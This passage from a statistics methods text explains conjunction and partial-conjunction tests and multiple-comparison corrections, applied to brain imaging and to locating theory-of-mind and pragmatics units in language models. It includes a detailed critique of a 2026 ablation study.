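The 1999 test is also a poor way to test the global null when the effects can differ. A unit with a very large effect in one task and none in the other two passes only 13.6% of the time, even with more stimuli, while the test based on the smallest p-value would detect it almost every time. Winkler and colleagues call the 1999 test inconsistent for this reason. Passing it supports the claim that a unit has an effect in at least one task, but other tests are better for establishing only that claim.

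Whether contrasts are congruent is sometimes debatable. Lehmann and colleagues made the same comparison of patients with controls in three cities, but the patients' diagnoses differed. All 12 in Berlin had the paranoid subtype, while six of the nine in Osaka had the undifferentiated subtype. The conjunction was meant to find differences from controls that were common to these varied groups. If the groups might differ in their effects, evidence that k > 0 can't show that the effects are common to all of them. The same limit applies to the different people in the 1999 paper and to two language models that run the same localizer.

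For incongruent contrasts, Friston and colleagues don't defend the global null. Their remedy for an unwanted effect that u of the tasks share, such as eye movements, is to show that k > u, and they had SPM changed to include this test. It supports a claim about more than u tasks, which may be all the researcher wants, but not a claim about every task. (The change also means that the phrase "a conjunction in SPM" can refer to any of several null hypotheses, depending on the version and the settings.)

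Different benchmarks for a language model are normally incongruent, and in that case the global null is the wrong one to test. If the tasks are arithmetic, grammar and theory of mind, a unit that responds only to digits has a real effect in one of them. A researcher would be correct to reject the global null, even though the unit is benchmark-specific. A unit that responds to the word "False" could have real effects in two of three tasks, if both happen to have more false answers among the targets, and it would pass the 1999 test more than a third of the time. A researcher can say that a unit responds in every benchmark tested only by rejecting the conjunction null.

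The most transparent way to support such a claim is to report each task's result separately as well as the conjunction. Osiurak, Federico and colleagues (2025) did this in *Shaping the physical world to our ends*, a study of how people reason about physical objects. In one experiment, 34 people chose tools for freeing a cube trapped in a glass box. In another, 35 people solved problems about physical situations, such as pouring water, and chose endings for comic strips. Some strips required only physical understanding, while others also required working out a character's intention. PF, an area of the left parietal lobe, was active in each of the four conditions and in their conjunction. Because PF passed the test in each condition separately, the claim that it was active in all four doesn't depend on which null hypothesis the conjunction analysis used.

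These separate results do not show whether the same spot within PF responded each time. Osiurak and colleagues also conclude that the area is involved in any situation that requires physical understanding. A conjunction test could not establish this, because rejecting the conjunction null shows an effect only in the tasks the researchers included.

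## An effect in most tasks

If a researcher requires an effect in every task, one badly built benchmark can exclude a general unit. Suppose a unit responds whenever a language model reasons about someone's beliefs, and a researcher tests it on five benchmarks. In the fifth, the control stories also require reasoning about the characters' beliefs, so the unit responds equally in both conditions and the contrast is zero. The unit then passes the conjunction test at most 5% of the time, however strongly it responds in the other four tasks and however many stimuli the researcher adds.

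A partial conjunction is the weaker claim that a component shows an effect in at least u of n tasks. Its null hypothesis is that fewer than u of the n effects are real. With u = 1 this is the global null, and with u = n it is the conjunction null. Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller published a general method for testing partial conjunctions in 2008. They wanted to find brain locations that are active in at least u of several cognitive tasks, according to *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (Bogomolov, 2021). The notation can be confusing because Friston and colleagues write "k > u", so their "k > 2" means "at least three".

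The table shows how much a researcher gains by relaxing the requirement. It gives the chance that a unit passes, if the five tests are independent and each has 80% power wherever there is an effect. (The two partial conjunctions use the Bonferroni-type test explained below.)

| Real effects | All five tasks | At least four | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all five tasks | 33% | 53% | 75% |
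| In four tasks, with the fifth benchmark badly built | 2% | 25% | 55% |

With many more stimuli, the second row would approach 5%, 100% and 100%.

The drawback is that the test can't distinguish a badly built benchmark from a genuine exception. A unit that responds to a feature of the wording shared by four benchmarks also passes "at least four of five". As with eye movements in brain imaging, u should be higher than the number of tasks that might share a confound. The researcher should also choose u before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to dismiss whichever benchmark a favoured unit failed as badly built.

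### A p-value for at least u of n

Sort a unit's p-values from smallest to largest and write p₍ᵤ₎ for the u-th smallest. The simplest p-value for a partial conjunction is

p(at least u of n) = (n − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

To see why this works, suppose the null hypothesis is true, so at most u − 1 effects are real. Then at least n − u + 1 tasks have no effect. Choose n − u + 1 of them, which leaves u − 1 other tasks. If the u-th smallest p-value is below some number c, then at least u p-values are below c. The other tasks can supply only u − 1 of these, so at least one must come from the chosen tasks, where there is no effect. Each chosen task has a p-value below c with probability at most c, and the chance that at least one of them does is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

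P(p₍ᵤ₎ ≤ c) ≤ (n − u + 1) × c

Setting c = 0.05/(n − u + 1) keeps the error rate at 5% or less. The sum is an upper limit however the tasks are related, so the test doesn't require the tasks to be independent. Adding up chances like this is called Bonferroni's method.

For p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.40 in five tasks, the calculation goes:

- at least one: 5 × 0.001 = 0.005
- at least two: 4 × 0.004 = 0.016
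- at least three: 3 × 0.01 = 0.03
- at least four: 2 × 0.03 = 0.06
- all five: 1 × 0.40 = 0.40

At the 5% level, the researcher can claim an effect in at least three tasks. Four of the p-values are below 0.05, but claiming an effect in all four tasks would overstate the evidence, because each test adds another chance of a false positive.

### Other ways of combining the p-values

Wang and Owen (2016), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, give a more general way to see the method. At least u of n effects are real exactly when every group of n − u + 1 tasks contains at least one real effect. A researcher could therefore test the global null in every such group and require a rejection each time. The hardest group to reject is the one with the largest p-values, so it is enough to ignore the u − 1 smallest p-values and test the global null on the rest. Different tests of the global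 null give different versions:

- Simes' method multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by n − u + 1, the next by (n − u + 1)/2, the next by (n − u + 1)/3 and so on, and takes the lowest result. It is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.
- Fisher's method multiplies the remaining p-values together and finds how often independent tests with no effects would give a product that small. If the product is q, it compares −2 ln q with a chi-squared distribution with 2(n − u + 1) degrees of freedom.
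- Stouffer's method converts each remaining p-value to a z-score, adds the scores and divides by √(n − u + 1). In this form, it also assumes independence.

For the same five p-values, the four versions give:

| Claim | Bonferroni | Simes | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000005 | 0.000003 |
| At least two | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| At least three | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
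| At least four | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| All five | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

All four versions support "at least three" here, but they can disagree. If the last p-value were 0.20 instead of 0.40, Fisher's method would give 0.037 for "at least four" and Stouffer's 0.027, while the other two would still give 0.06. Several moderately small p-values together lower the result from Fisher's and Stouffer's methods, but not from Bonferroni's.

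An older test raises only the largest p-value to the power n − u + 1. It requires the p-values to be independent unless u = n, and it gives 0.40³ = 0.064 for "at least three" in the example. A single benchmark with a large p-value can therefore still prevent a significant result, which relaxing the requirement was meant to avoid.

Wang and Owen explain that a partial conjunction p-value measures evidence about the number of effects. It ignores the smallest p-values because three enormous effects provide almost no evidence about whether there is a fourth. In one case they consider, three p-values are 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and a fourth is 0.049. In another, all four are 0.048. The second case counts as slightly stronger evidence for "at least four of five".

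### How many tasks, and which ones

A researcher can test u = 1, 2, 3 and so on, stopping at the first null hypothesis that isn't rejected. Heller (2011), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, proves that this gives a lower confidence bound on the number of real effects. If the true number is k, the bound is too high only if the researcher rejects the null hypothesis for u = k + 1. That null hypothesis is true, so this happens at most 5% of the time. In the worked example, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the unit has an effect in at least three of the five tasks, with no further correction for having tried several values of u.

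The order matters because the Bonferroni values don't always rise with u. If the last p-value were 0.04 instead of 0.40, "at least four" would still give 0.06, while "all five" would give 0.04. A researcher who tests in order would stop at three, but one who had planned only the conjunction test could claim all five. Simes' method avoids this inconsistency by giving 0.04 for both claims.

A lower bound on the number of tasks with an effect doesn't by itself identify those tasks. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, separate the problem of counting the datasets on which one language-processing algorithm beats another from the problem of identifying them. In one comparison, they tested two parsers, programs that work out the grammar of sentences, on seven genres of English text. The first parser was significantly better in two genres,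 with p-values of 0.005 and 0.038, and the other five p-values lay between 0.08 and 0.17. Bonferroni's method supports an advantage in at least one genre, while Fisher's supports an advantage in at least five. Five results that all favor the first parser would be unusual if it had no advantage in most of those genres, but the calculation doesn't show which five genres have a real advantage.

With Bonferroni's method, the researcher can also name the tasks. Dror and colleagues point out that its count matches that of Holm's procedure, which compares the smallest of n p-values with 0.05/n, the next with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on, until one fails. For the five tasks above, the first three p-values pass (0.001 against 0.01, 0.004 against 0.0125, and 0.01 against 0.0167), and the fourth fails (0.03 against 0.025). The researcher can name those three tasks with at most a 5% chance that any of them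 is wrong. Fisher's method gives no such guarantee for the tasks with the smallest p-values, and its count can also be wrong when the tests are related. In a simulation with 100 tests, many of them correlated, and no real effects, Fisher's method gave a count of at least one 23% of the time, compared with 5% for Bonferroni's.

The number of tasks with an effect may be enough to show that a component is general. Holm's procedure is the better choice for a researcher who plans to rewrite the benchmarks that produced no response, because the researcher needs to know which ones they are.

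### Testing thousands of units at once

The discussion so far concerns one unit. When testing 131,072 units, a researcher could divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of units, which makes even one false claim unlikely. A few false entries do little harm in a list of candidates for further experiments, so researchers making such a list usually control the false discovery rate instead. This rate is the expected proportion of false claims among all claims made.

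The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest of the m units' p-values is at most 0.05 × i/m, and accepts the i units with the smallest p-values. If 2,000 of the 131,072 units pass, the threshold is about 0.0008, compared with about 0.0000004 when 0.05 is divided by the number of units.

*Detecting Multiple Replicating Signals using Adaptive Filtering Procedures* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2016) shows that applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure directly to partial conjunction p-values loses a great deal of power. Suppose that, across two independent tasks, 1,000 units have strong effects in both, 5,000 in exactly one, and 125,072 in neither. At a threshold of 0.001 in each task, a unit with one strong effect passes falsely with probability 0.001, but a unit with none passes with probability of only one in a million,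 so we expect about 5 false passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure treats all 131,072 units as having the higher probability, which gives 131 expected false passes. With roughly 1,000 passes in total, it estimates the false discovery rate at about 13%, when the true rate is about 0.5%, and therefore requires a stricter threshold.

Wang and colleagues' method, adaFilter, counts only the units that could plausibly pass. With two tasks, these are the units whose smaller p-value is below the threshold. The example has about 6,250 such units, so the estimate of false passes falls from 131 to about 6. For general u, a unit counts towards the correction only if (n − u + 1) times its (u − 1)-th smallest p-value is below the threshold.

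A side effect of the gain in power is that whether one unit in a language model counts as general could depend on how the other units behave. Suppose there are only two units and two tasks. Unit A has p-values of 0.04 and 0.045, and unit B has 0.5 and 0.6. After correction for two units, neither is significant in either task. But the version of adaFilter that controls the chance of any false claim leaves unit B out of the correction, so unit A's larger p-value, 0.045, is compared with 0.05, and unit A is accepted as responding in both tasks. If unit B's first p-value were 0.03, unit B would be included in the correction, the threshold would drop to 0.025, and unit A would fail, although its own p-values had not changed.

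CoFilter is one of two other methods that deal with the same problem. It keeps the units whose partial conjunction p-values are below a cut-off such as 0.1, divides those p-values by the cut-off, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the units that remain. If the p-values of units without a true partial conjunction were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a cut-off of 0.1 would leave about 13,100 of the 131,072 units, and the division would cancel the benefit of having fewer units. In practice these p-values tend to be large, so fewer units remain. If only 4,000 remain, the correction is less than a third as severe as it would be for all 131,072.

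The Benjamini–Heller–Yekutieli procedure (BHY) gives every unit its own lower bound. It first uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select the units that show an effect in at least one task. For each selected unit, it then raises u until the partial conjunction p-value exceeds 0.05 times the fraction of units selected. If it selects a tenth of all units, the limit is 0.005. At that limit, the bound for the unit in the worked example falls from three to two, because its Fisher p-values are 0.0003 for "at least two" and 0.006 for "at least three".

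### How the three methods compare

In *Partial Conjunction Analysis in Neuroimaging*, Dey, Vesely and Dickhaus (2026) compared adaFilter, CoFilter and BHY on simulated and real brain data, looking for effects across people rather than tasks. They simulated 10 people with 1,000 voxels each and made every real effect strong enough to be detected 95% of the time. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times at each of four levels of correlation between voxels. They counted a voxel as a false discovery if its lower bound on the number of people with an effect exceeded the true number.

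All three methods kept the average false discovery rate below the 5% target. With uncorrelated voxels, the rate was 3.5% for adaFilter, 4.1% for BHY and 2.6% for CoFilter, and it was lower for all three at a correlation of 0.9. But when the voxels were strongly correlated, up to 60% of BHY's discoveries in a single run were false. A researcher who studies one model has only one run, so an acceptable average gives limited assurance about that run if the model's units are strongly correlated.

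In the simulation, adaFilter had more power for "at least two", and BHY had the most for larger values of u. (The abstract credits CoFilter with doing well at low values instead.) The real data gave a different ranking. Dey and colleagues used scans of ten people moving their left and right hands, with 82,984 voxels, and counted how many voxels each method accepted:

| Claim | adaFilter | BHY | CoFilter |
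|---|---|---|---|
| Active in at least 2 of 10 people | 4,215 | 4,087 | 4,346 |
| At least 5 | 1,749 | 1,799 | 1,982 |
| At least 8 | 700 | 616 | 689 |
| All 10 | 131 | 80 | 60 |

BHY never accepted the most voxels in the real scans, even at the high values of u where it had led in the simulation. Nobody knows which voxels are truly active, so a higher count could mean more power or more errors. BHY controls the false discovery rate for all values of u together, which is a stronger guarantee than that of the other two methods, which control it only for one value fixed in advance. Dey and colleagues conclude that no method is best in general and recommend choosing by the value of u that matters most. The choice has to be made before seeing the results, because trying all three methods and reporting the longest list would undo the error control.

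Dey and colleagues used two-sided p-values, but a claim that a language model component responds in the same way in several tasks needs one-sided ones. The simulation also included only positive correlations between voxels, whereas some units in a network become less active as others become more active. Bogomolov proves that BHY remains valid under a certain kind of positive dependence within each study, and offers a more conservative variant for arbitrary dependence, which may be safer for language models.

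No one seems to have applied partial conjunction tests to network components yet. Dror and colleagues' work is close in subject, but it compares whole algorithms. Studies of units usually rank them instead. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) takes the top 1% of units for each of 67 grammatical phenomena and measures how much the sets overlap. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) computes Welch's t between acceptable and unacceptable sentences for every neuron and selects the top 5% in each module. It describes these neurons as responding "significantly", although it selects them by rank rather than by p-value.

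The missing step is small, because each t-statistic already corresponds to a p-value. With one p-value per phenomenon, a researcher could report with a stated error rate that a unit responds to, for example, at least 20 of 67 phenomena.

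## The minimum-statistic test applied to language models

In February 2026, Polina Tsvilodub and colleagues applied the strict test to language models in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They asked whether a model uses the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, working out what a speaker intends when the literal words are not enough, as with irony.

The study first compared the accuracy of 48 models on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other (r = 0.68). Larger models were better at both, which could produce this correlation even if the two abilities shared no units. Accuracy on theory of mind also predicted accuracy on pragmatics better than two general language benchmarks did, but accuracy alone can't show whether the same units are involved in both. The study therefore examined the internals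 of 20 of the models, which had between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

### Four sets of stories and two scores

Tsvilodub and colleagues built four localizers, which they call suites because some contain several kinds of target or control. They took stories from published brain-imaging experiments and had GPT-5 write 100 new ones of each kind, 1,400 in all.

| Suite | Targets | Controls | Target–control pairs |
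|---|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | False beliefs; desires | Outdated photographs and records; descriptions of people; descriptions of nonhuman things; hidden mechanical causes | 8 |
| CommunicativeIntent | Deceptive remarks; ironic remarks | Literal remarks; irrelevant remarks | 4 |
| GameBeliefs | Why a player in a money game acted as they did | What the players ended up with | 1 |
| MoralIntent | Someone knowingly puts another person in danger | Someone comes to harm by accident | 1 |

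Every story ends in a question with answer options, and they recorded each unit's activity at the last token before the answer. They then gave each unit one of two scores:

simple score = t(all targets pooled, all controls pooled)

conjunctive score = the lowest t among all the target–control pairs

The two scores can disagree sharply. Suppose a unit is one standard deviation more active on false-belief stories than on everything else in LatentBeliefs, and treats desire stories like the controls. Pooling compares 200 targets with 400 controls and gives t ≈ 5.3, which is high enough to pass even after a correction for 131,072 units. In the separate comparisons, the false-belief stories give t ≈ 7 against each control, but the desire stories give values around zero, so the unit fails the conjunctive test. (The eight comparisons reuse the same stories and are therefore correlated, which the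 strict test allows.)

GameBeliefs and MoralIntent have only one pair each, so for each of them the simple and conjunctive scores are identical. Tsvilodub and colleagues also pooled all four suites into a simple localizer called "all", and combined LatentBeliefs with CommunicativeIntent into a conjunctive localizer. This combined localizer has four kinds of target and six kinds of control, which gives 24 pairs. In total there are eight localizers, five simple and three conjunctive.

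They selected a unit if its score was significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons. When more than 1% of a model's units passed, they kept only the 1% with the largest absolute scores. As a control for the ablations, they used the same number of units with the smallest absolute scores.

### How well the selections held up on new stories

To check the selections, Tsvilodub and colleagues chose units using 90% of the stories and tested them on the other 10%, repeating this for ten different splits. The "all", MoralIntent and GameBeliefs localizers gave a significant difference in at least nine of the ten splits, and the simple versions of LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent did so in at least eight. The conjunctive versions did so in only five to seven. A coding error excluded the combined localizer from this check.

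The lower figure is a little surprising. A unit that is more active on every kind of target than on every kind of control must also be more active on targets overall, so units that pass the stricter test should replicate well on held-out stories. The cause may be noise, since each held-out split has only about ten stories of each kind. Or the conjunctive score may have selected units that respond in opposite directions in different comparisons, which the paper's formula would allow.

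The suites also picked out different parts of the models. In the Qwen models, the CommunicativeIntent units were concentrated in the last layers, while the LatentBeliefs units were in the middle and late layers. If there were a single set of theory-of-mind units, the suites' results should have agreed more closely.

### What happened when they removed the units

Tsvilodub and colleagues set the selected units to zero and measured accuracy on theory of mind, pragmatics and two general language benchmarks. They made six predictions, numbered P1.1 to P3.2, and tested them with a regression that averages over all 20 models and eight localizers. Brackets give 95% credible intervals, ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. They call an effect "credible" if its interval excludes zero.

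| Prediction | Estimate |
|---|---|
| P1.1: removing the selected units lowers theory-of-mind accuracy | 0.25 [0.14, 0.35] |
| P1.2: it does so more than removing the control units | 0.06 [0.02, 0.11] |
| P2.1: removing the selected units lowers pragmatics accuracy | 0.30 [0.20, 0.39] |
| P2.2: it does so more than removing the control units | 0.07 [0.02, 0.12] |
| P3.1: removing the selected units does not lower general language accuracy | 0.13 [−0.10, 0.35] |
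| P3.2: it lowers pragmatics accuracy more than general language accuracy | 0.17 [−0.07, 0.41] |

They count every prediction except P3.2 as supported, and describe the evidence for shared units as suggestive.

The effects that matter most are small. If the estimates are in log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of regression, a model with 70% accuracy on theory of mind would fall to about 64.5% without the selected units and to about 66% without the control units. Removing the control units, which supposedly have nothing to do with theory of mind, would lower accuracy about three quarters as much as removing the selected units.

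P3.1 is also weaker than it looks because it counts the lack of a credible effect as a success. The interval for general language includes losses of up to 0.35, more than the estimated loss on theory of mind. Since P3.2 failed as well, the study doesn't show that the damage was specific to social reasoning.

The average also hides large differences between localizers. This table gives the extra loss from removing the selected units rather than the control units:

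| Localizer | Theory of mind | Pragmatics |
|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs (simple) | 0.49 [0.36, 0.61] | 0.50 [0.39, 0.63] |
| LatentBeliefs (simple) | 0.27 [0.14, 0.40] | 0.22 [0.09, 0.34] |
| LatentBeliefs (conjunctive) | 0.14 [0.00, 0.27] | 0.15 [0.02, 0.28] |
| Combined (conjunctive) | −0.04 [−0.17, 0.09] | −0.10 [−0.22, 0.03] |
| All (simple) | −0.05 [−0.19, 0.08] | 0.05 [−0.07, 0.17] |
| CommunicativeIntent (simple) | −0.05 [−0.19, 0.08] | −0.05 [−0.18, 0.07] |
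| MoralIntent (simple) | −0.11 [−0.24, 0.02] | −0.08 [−0.20, 0.05] |
| CommunicativeIntent (conjunctive) | −0.12 [−0.24, 0.02] | −0.13 [−0.26, −0.01] |

The seven estimates other than GameBeliefs average about 0.01 in both columns. GameBeliefs has only one pair of conditions, so the study's strongest result did not use the minimum statistic. Of the study's localizers, the combined one comes closest to a direct test of the hypothesis, because it selects only units that respond to beliefs and desires and also to irony and deception. Removing those units did no more harm than removing the control units.

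GameBeliefs also has a confound that could explain much of its effect. In the published example, the target question ends "Ben evidently believes that" and the control question ends "Ben will now have". For models with a chat template, the prompt stopped at these words, and Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded the activity there. A unit that helps the model choose between starting a clause and naming a sum of money would separate the two conditions without representing anyone's beliefs, and removing it might hurt performance on many tasks. Removing the GameBeliefs units credibly lowered accuracy on the general language benchmarks (0.36 [0.06, 0.64]), which no other localizer's units did. The questions in CommunicativeIntent are the same for targets and controls, and both MoralIntent examples end in "was". Neither suite's selected units mattered more than its control units. Four suites are too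 few to establish a pattern, but GameBeliefs would be easy to rerun with matching final words.

A further experiment on 13 models points to a different confound. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested them on entity tracking, where a model reads what several boxes contain and then completes a statement about one of them. For most suites, including LatentBeliefs and GameBeliefs, removing the selected units hurt this task most, although it doesn't involve beliefs. The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent. They suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may both rely on entity tracking. The tasks would then really share units, but those units would track where things are, which is a much broader function than reasoning about minds.

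### Whether the two scores are interchangeable

The simple and conjunctive methods shared 50% of their units for LatentBeliefs and 66% for CommunicativeIntent. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible difference between the methods in the effects of ablation, and suggest that the two may be interchangeable.

The intervals are too wide to show that the two methods are equivalent. For LatentBeliefs, the simple method's extra loss over the control units is 0.10 higher than the conjunctive method's, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.23. The simple method's extra loss is about 0.25, so the data are compatible with no difference and also with the conjunctive method losing almost the whole effect. To show equivalence, researchers must choose the largest negligible difference in advance and then show that the entire interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 0.05, all four of the study's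 comparisons would fail, because each interval extends to at least 0.15. All four estimates also favor the simple method.

Even a precise estimate of zero wouldn't show that the methods choose equally general units. The units that both methods chose could cause most of the damage, in which case the other units would hardly matter. Tsvilodub and colleagues also raise the possibility that only a subset of the units matters. A researcher could check by separately ablating the units both methods chose, those only the simple method chose, and those only the conjunctive method chose.

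Another difficulty is that many of the theory-of-mind test datasets are false-belief tasks. Removing a unit that responds only to false beliefs would lower accuracy on these tasks, just as removing a general unit would. The conjunctive score is meant to distinguish these two kinds of unit, but average accuracy on such datasets can't show whether it does.

### When a negative response raises the score

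The printed formula takes the lowest t-value with its sign, and the 1% cap then ranks units by absolute value. In that order, a single strongly negative comparison is enough for a high rank. The last column of this table shows a rule that avoids the problem:

| t-values in two comparisons | Lowest t | Absolute value of the lowest t | Smallest magnitude if the signs agree, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
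| +6 and +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| +6 and +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| +6 and −6 | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| +0.1 and −6 | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| −6 and −5 | −6 | 6 | 5 |

The unit with +6 and −6 responds in opposite directions, yet it outranks the unit with +6 and +5. The unit with +0.1 and −6 hardly responds in one comparison, yet it gets the same score as the unit with +6 and −6.

This could matter a great deal for the combined localizer, whose CommunicativeIntent stories offer four answers (literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless) and whose LatentBeliefs stories offer two. A unit that responds to a list of four options would be much more active on ironic remarks than on descriptions of penguins, and much less active on false-belief stories than on literal remarks. Its lowest t would be strongly negative and its absolute score very high, although a conjunction should exclude it because it responds to the answer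 format.

It is unclear whether this happened. Neither the paper nor its appendix specifies whether a strongly negative score counted as significant, which depends on the released code rather than the formula. The reported counts suggest that such scores did not count. Adding comparisons can only lower a signed minimum, and prompts as different as those in the two suites should give many units at least one strongly negative t. If these scores had counted, the combined localizer should have found many significant units, but Tsvilodub and colleagues report that it often found fewer than 1%. Perhaps only positive scores could pass, in which case taking the absolute value afterwards did no harm. Tsvilodub and colleagues may instead have taken the smallest magnitude regardless of sign, which would exclude the unit with +0.1 and −6 but still accept the one with +6 and −6.

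The choice of control units has a related problem. If a unit's lowest t is close to zero, none of its other t-values can be much below zero, and some may be large. A unit that does not respond to the LatentBeliefs contrasts would have a lowest t of about −1.1 on average, because the lowest of eight noisy values tends to be negative. The conjunctive control units would therefore tend to resemble the target units, which makes it harder for the selected units to do more damage than the controls. Randomly chosen units from the same layers would be a fairer comparison.

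*What to do if N is two?* (2021), which concerns conjunctions across individual animals or people, sets the condition that the effect must have the same direction in every individual and that the researcher must specify this direction in advance. For a language model, the equivalent rule is:

score = the smallest |t| if every t has the same sign; otherwise 0

To test whether a component responds in the same direction in every comparison, a researcher can require matching signs and a two-sided p-value below 0.05 in each one. The 5% limit on false passes still holds.

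It is reasonable to accept units that are consistently less active on the targets, because whether "more theory of mind" corresponds to a higher or lower number is arbitrary in a model such as Llama. Reversing the sign of one coordinate throughout the network, along with the signs of all the weights that write to it or read from it, would not change the model's answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore had reason to use absolute values, but the check for matching signs has to come first. A researcher who has predicted higher activity, as in most brain imaging, should accept only positive scores.

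### Why a significant response can be too small to matter

As with the people-counting unit, adding stimuli raises t even if the response stays the same. Write d for the difference between the average activity on targets and controls, measured in standard deviations. With n stimuli of each kind,

t ≈ d × √(n/2)

After a correction for 131,072 units, a unit needs a t of about 5. The last column gives the chance that the unit is more active on a randomly chosen target than on a randomly chosen control, if its activity follows a bell curve:

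| Stimuli of each kind | d needed for t = 5 | Chance that the target gives the higher activity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 51% |

If *On Emergent Social World Models* used this sort of correction, only fairly large effects could pass with 100 stories of each kind. But text is easy to generate, and a researcher who had a model write 100,000 stories could find statistically significant units that barely distinguish the two conditions.

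Two sets of texts always differ in many small ways, so almost no unit has exactly the same average activity on both. With enough stimuli, nearly every unit will be significant in every task, so a conjunction doesn't solve this problem. If the directions of these tiny effects were random and independent, a quarter of all units would still have matching signs in three tasks, which is about 32,800 units in Llama 3 8B.

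A researcher can deal with this by changing the null hypothesis. Instead of testing whether d is zero, they choose the smallest effect worth caring about, δ, and test whether d is greater than δ in every task:

t = (d − δ) / √(2/n)

Suppose δ is 0.2 and there are 10,000 stimuli of each kind. A unit with an observed d of 0.25 has t ≈ 17.7 when tested against zero but only t ≈ 3.5 when tested against δ, so it fails. A unit with an observed d of 0.30 has t ≈ 7.1 against δ and passes. The 1% cap can't replace δ because it doesn't set a minimum effect size.

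No value of δ is obviously correct, but a network with random weights offers one guide because it shows what effect sizes can appear without training. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, looked for units in vision models that respond to faces, bodies or scenes. A face unit had to respond more to faces than to every other category, with t > 7 in each comparison. With 288 images per category, that is a d of about 0.58. All the trained networks had such units, while none of 20 untrained ones met the criterion across faces, bodies and scenes. With the threshold lowered to t > 3, some units in untrained networks passed too, but their preferences didn't consistently hold for new images.

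### Similar tests in other networks

No other study of language models seems to have used the minimum statistic on units. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 46 tasks but measures how much the top neurons overlap between pairs of tasks.

Studies of vision networks fairly often require a unit to respond more to its preferred category than to each control category separately, though the criteria vary. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* keeps the units that pass a significance test against each of the other categories, with a correction for the false discovery rate. *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* uses effect size instead of significance. Its word units must respond more to words than to faces, houses, bodies and tools by three standard deviations,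 a threshold that doesn't become easier to meet as the number of images grows.

The two criteria can give very different impressions of the same units. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports 309 units that prefer bodies to other categories, with t = 26.4, but the average preference is only about 0.21 standard deviations. The t-value is high because the test was across units, and hundreds of them slightly prefer bodies. The units also responded about as strongly to faces as to bodies, so a conjunction that included a comparison with faces would probably have excluded most of them.

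These vision tests vary the controls but keep the target category the same, so a unit could pass because of a quirk in one set of face photographs. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* addresses this by looking for units whose preference for faces or scenes holds across several standard image sets. Researchers could do the same for theory of mind by independently writing several false-belief suites, each with its own question format, and requiring a unit to respond in the same direction in all of them.

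## Which independence assumptions matter, and what happens when they fail

Researchers can save effort when writing several suites for one function by comparing every suite with the same control stories, or by having a program fill names and places into a few templates. Both shortcuts make measurements dependent, meaning that the noise in one carries information about the noise in another. A language model normally gives the same activity each time it reads the same text, so this noise comes from which texts the researcher happened to write or sample.

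### Contrasts that share a control condition

Suppose a researcher compares false-belief stories (A) and desire stories (B) with the same set of physical descriptions (C). Each set has n stories, and a unit's activity has variance σ² in every set. Using A, B and C for the unit's average activity on each set,

variance of (A − C) = σ²/n + σ²/n = 2σ²/n

covariance of (A − C) and (B − C) = variance of C = σ²/n

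correlation = (σ²/n) / (2σ²/n) = 0.5

The variance of (B − C) is also 2σ²/n. The covariance comes entirely from C, because the A stories and B stories are separate.

The 1999 test of the global null multiplies probabilities across tasks, so it needs independent tests. For two tasks, it requires a p-value below √0.05 ≈ 0.224 in each. If neither effect is real and the two test statistics have a correlation of 0.5, both pass about 10% of the time. The error grows with the number of tasks that share the control:

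| Tasks | p-value required in each | False passes, independent tests | False passes, shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.224 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.368 | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.549 | 5% | 21% |

Sharing a control between tests increases false passes by a larger factor when the threshold is corrected for many units. With two tasks and a correction for 131,072 units, each p-value has to be below about 0.0006. If no unit has an effect, the expected number of false passes in the whole network is 0.05 when the tests are independent, but three or four when they share a control.

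Nichols and colleagues showed that the conjunction-null test stays valid when the two tests share a control. When neither effect is real, the shared control raises the chance of passing both tests at p < 0.05 from 0.25% to about 1.2%, which is still below 5%.

A shared control also invalidates the partial conjunction test that Friston and colleagues proposed, which raises the largest p-value to a power. The test finds an effect in at least two of three tasks when the largest p-value is below 0.224. Suppose a unit always passes in the first task and has no effect in the other two. It falsely passes the test whenever both remaining p-values are below 0.224, which happens 5% of the time if they are independent and 10% of the time if they share a control. The test is valid under dependence only when the claim covers every task, because the exponent is then 1 and there are no probabilities to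 multiply.

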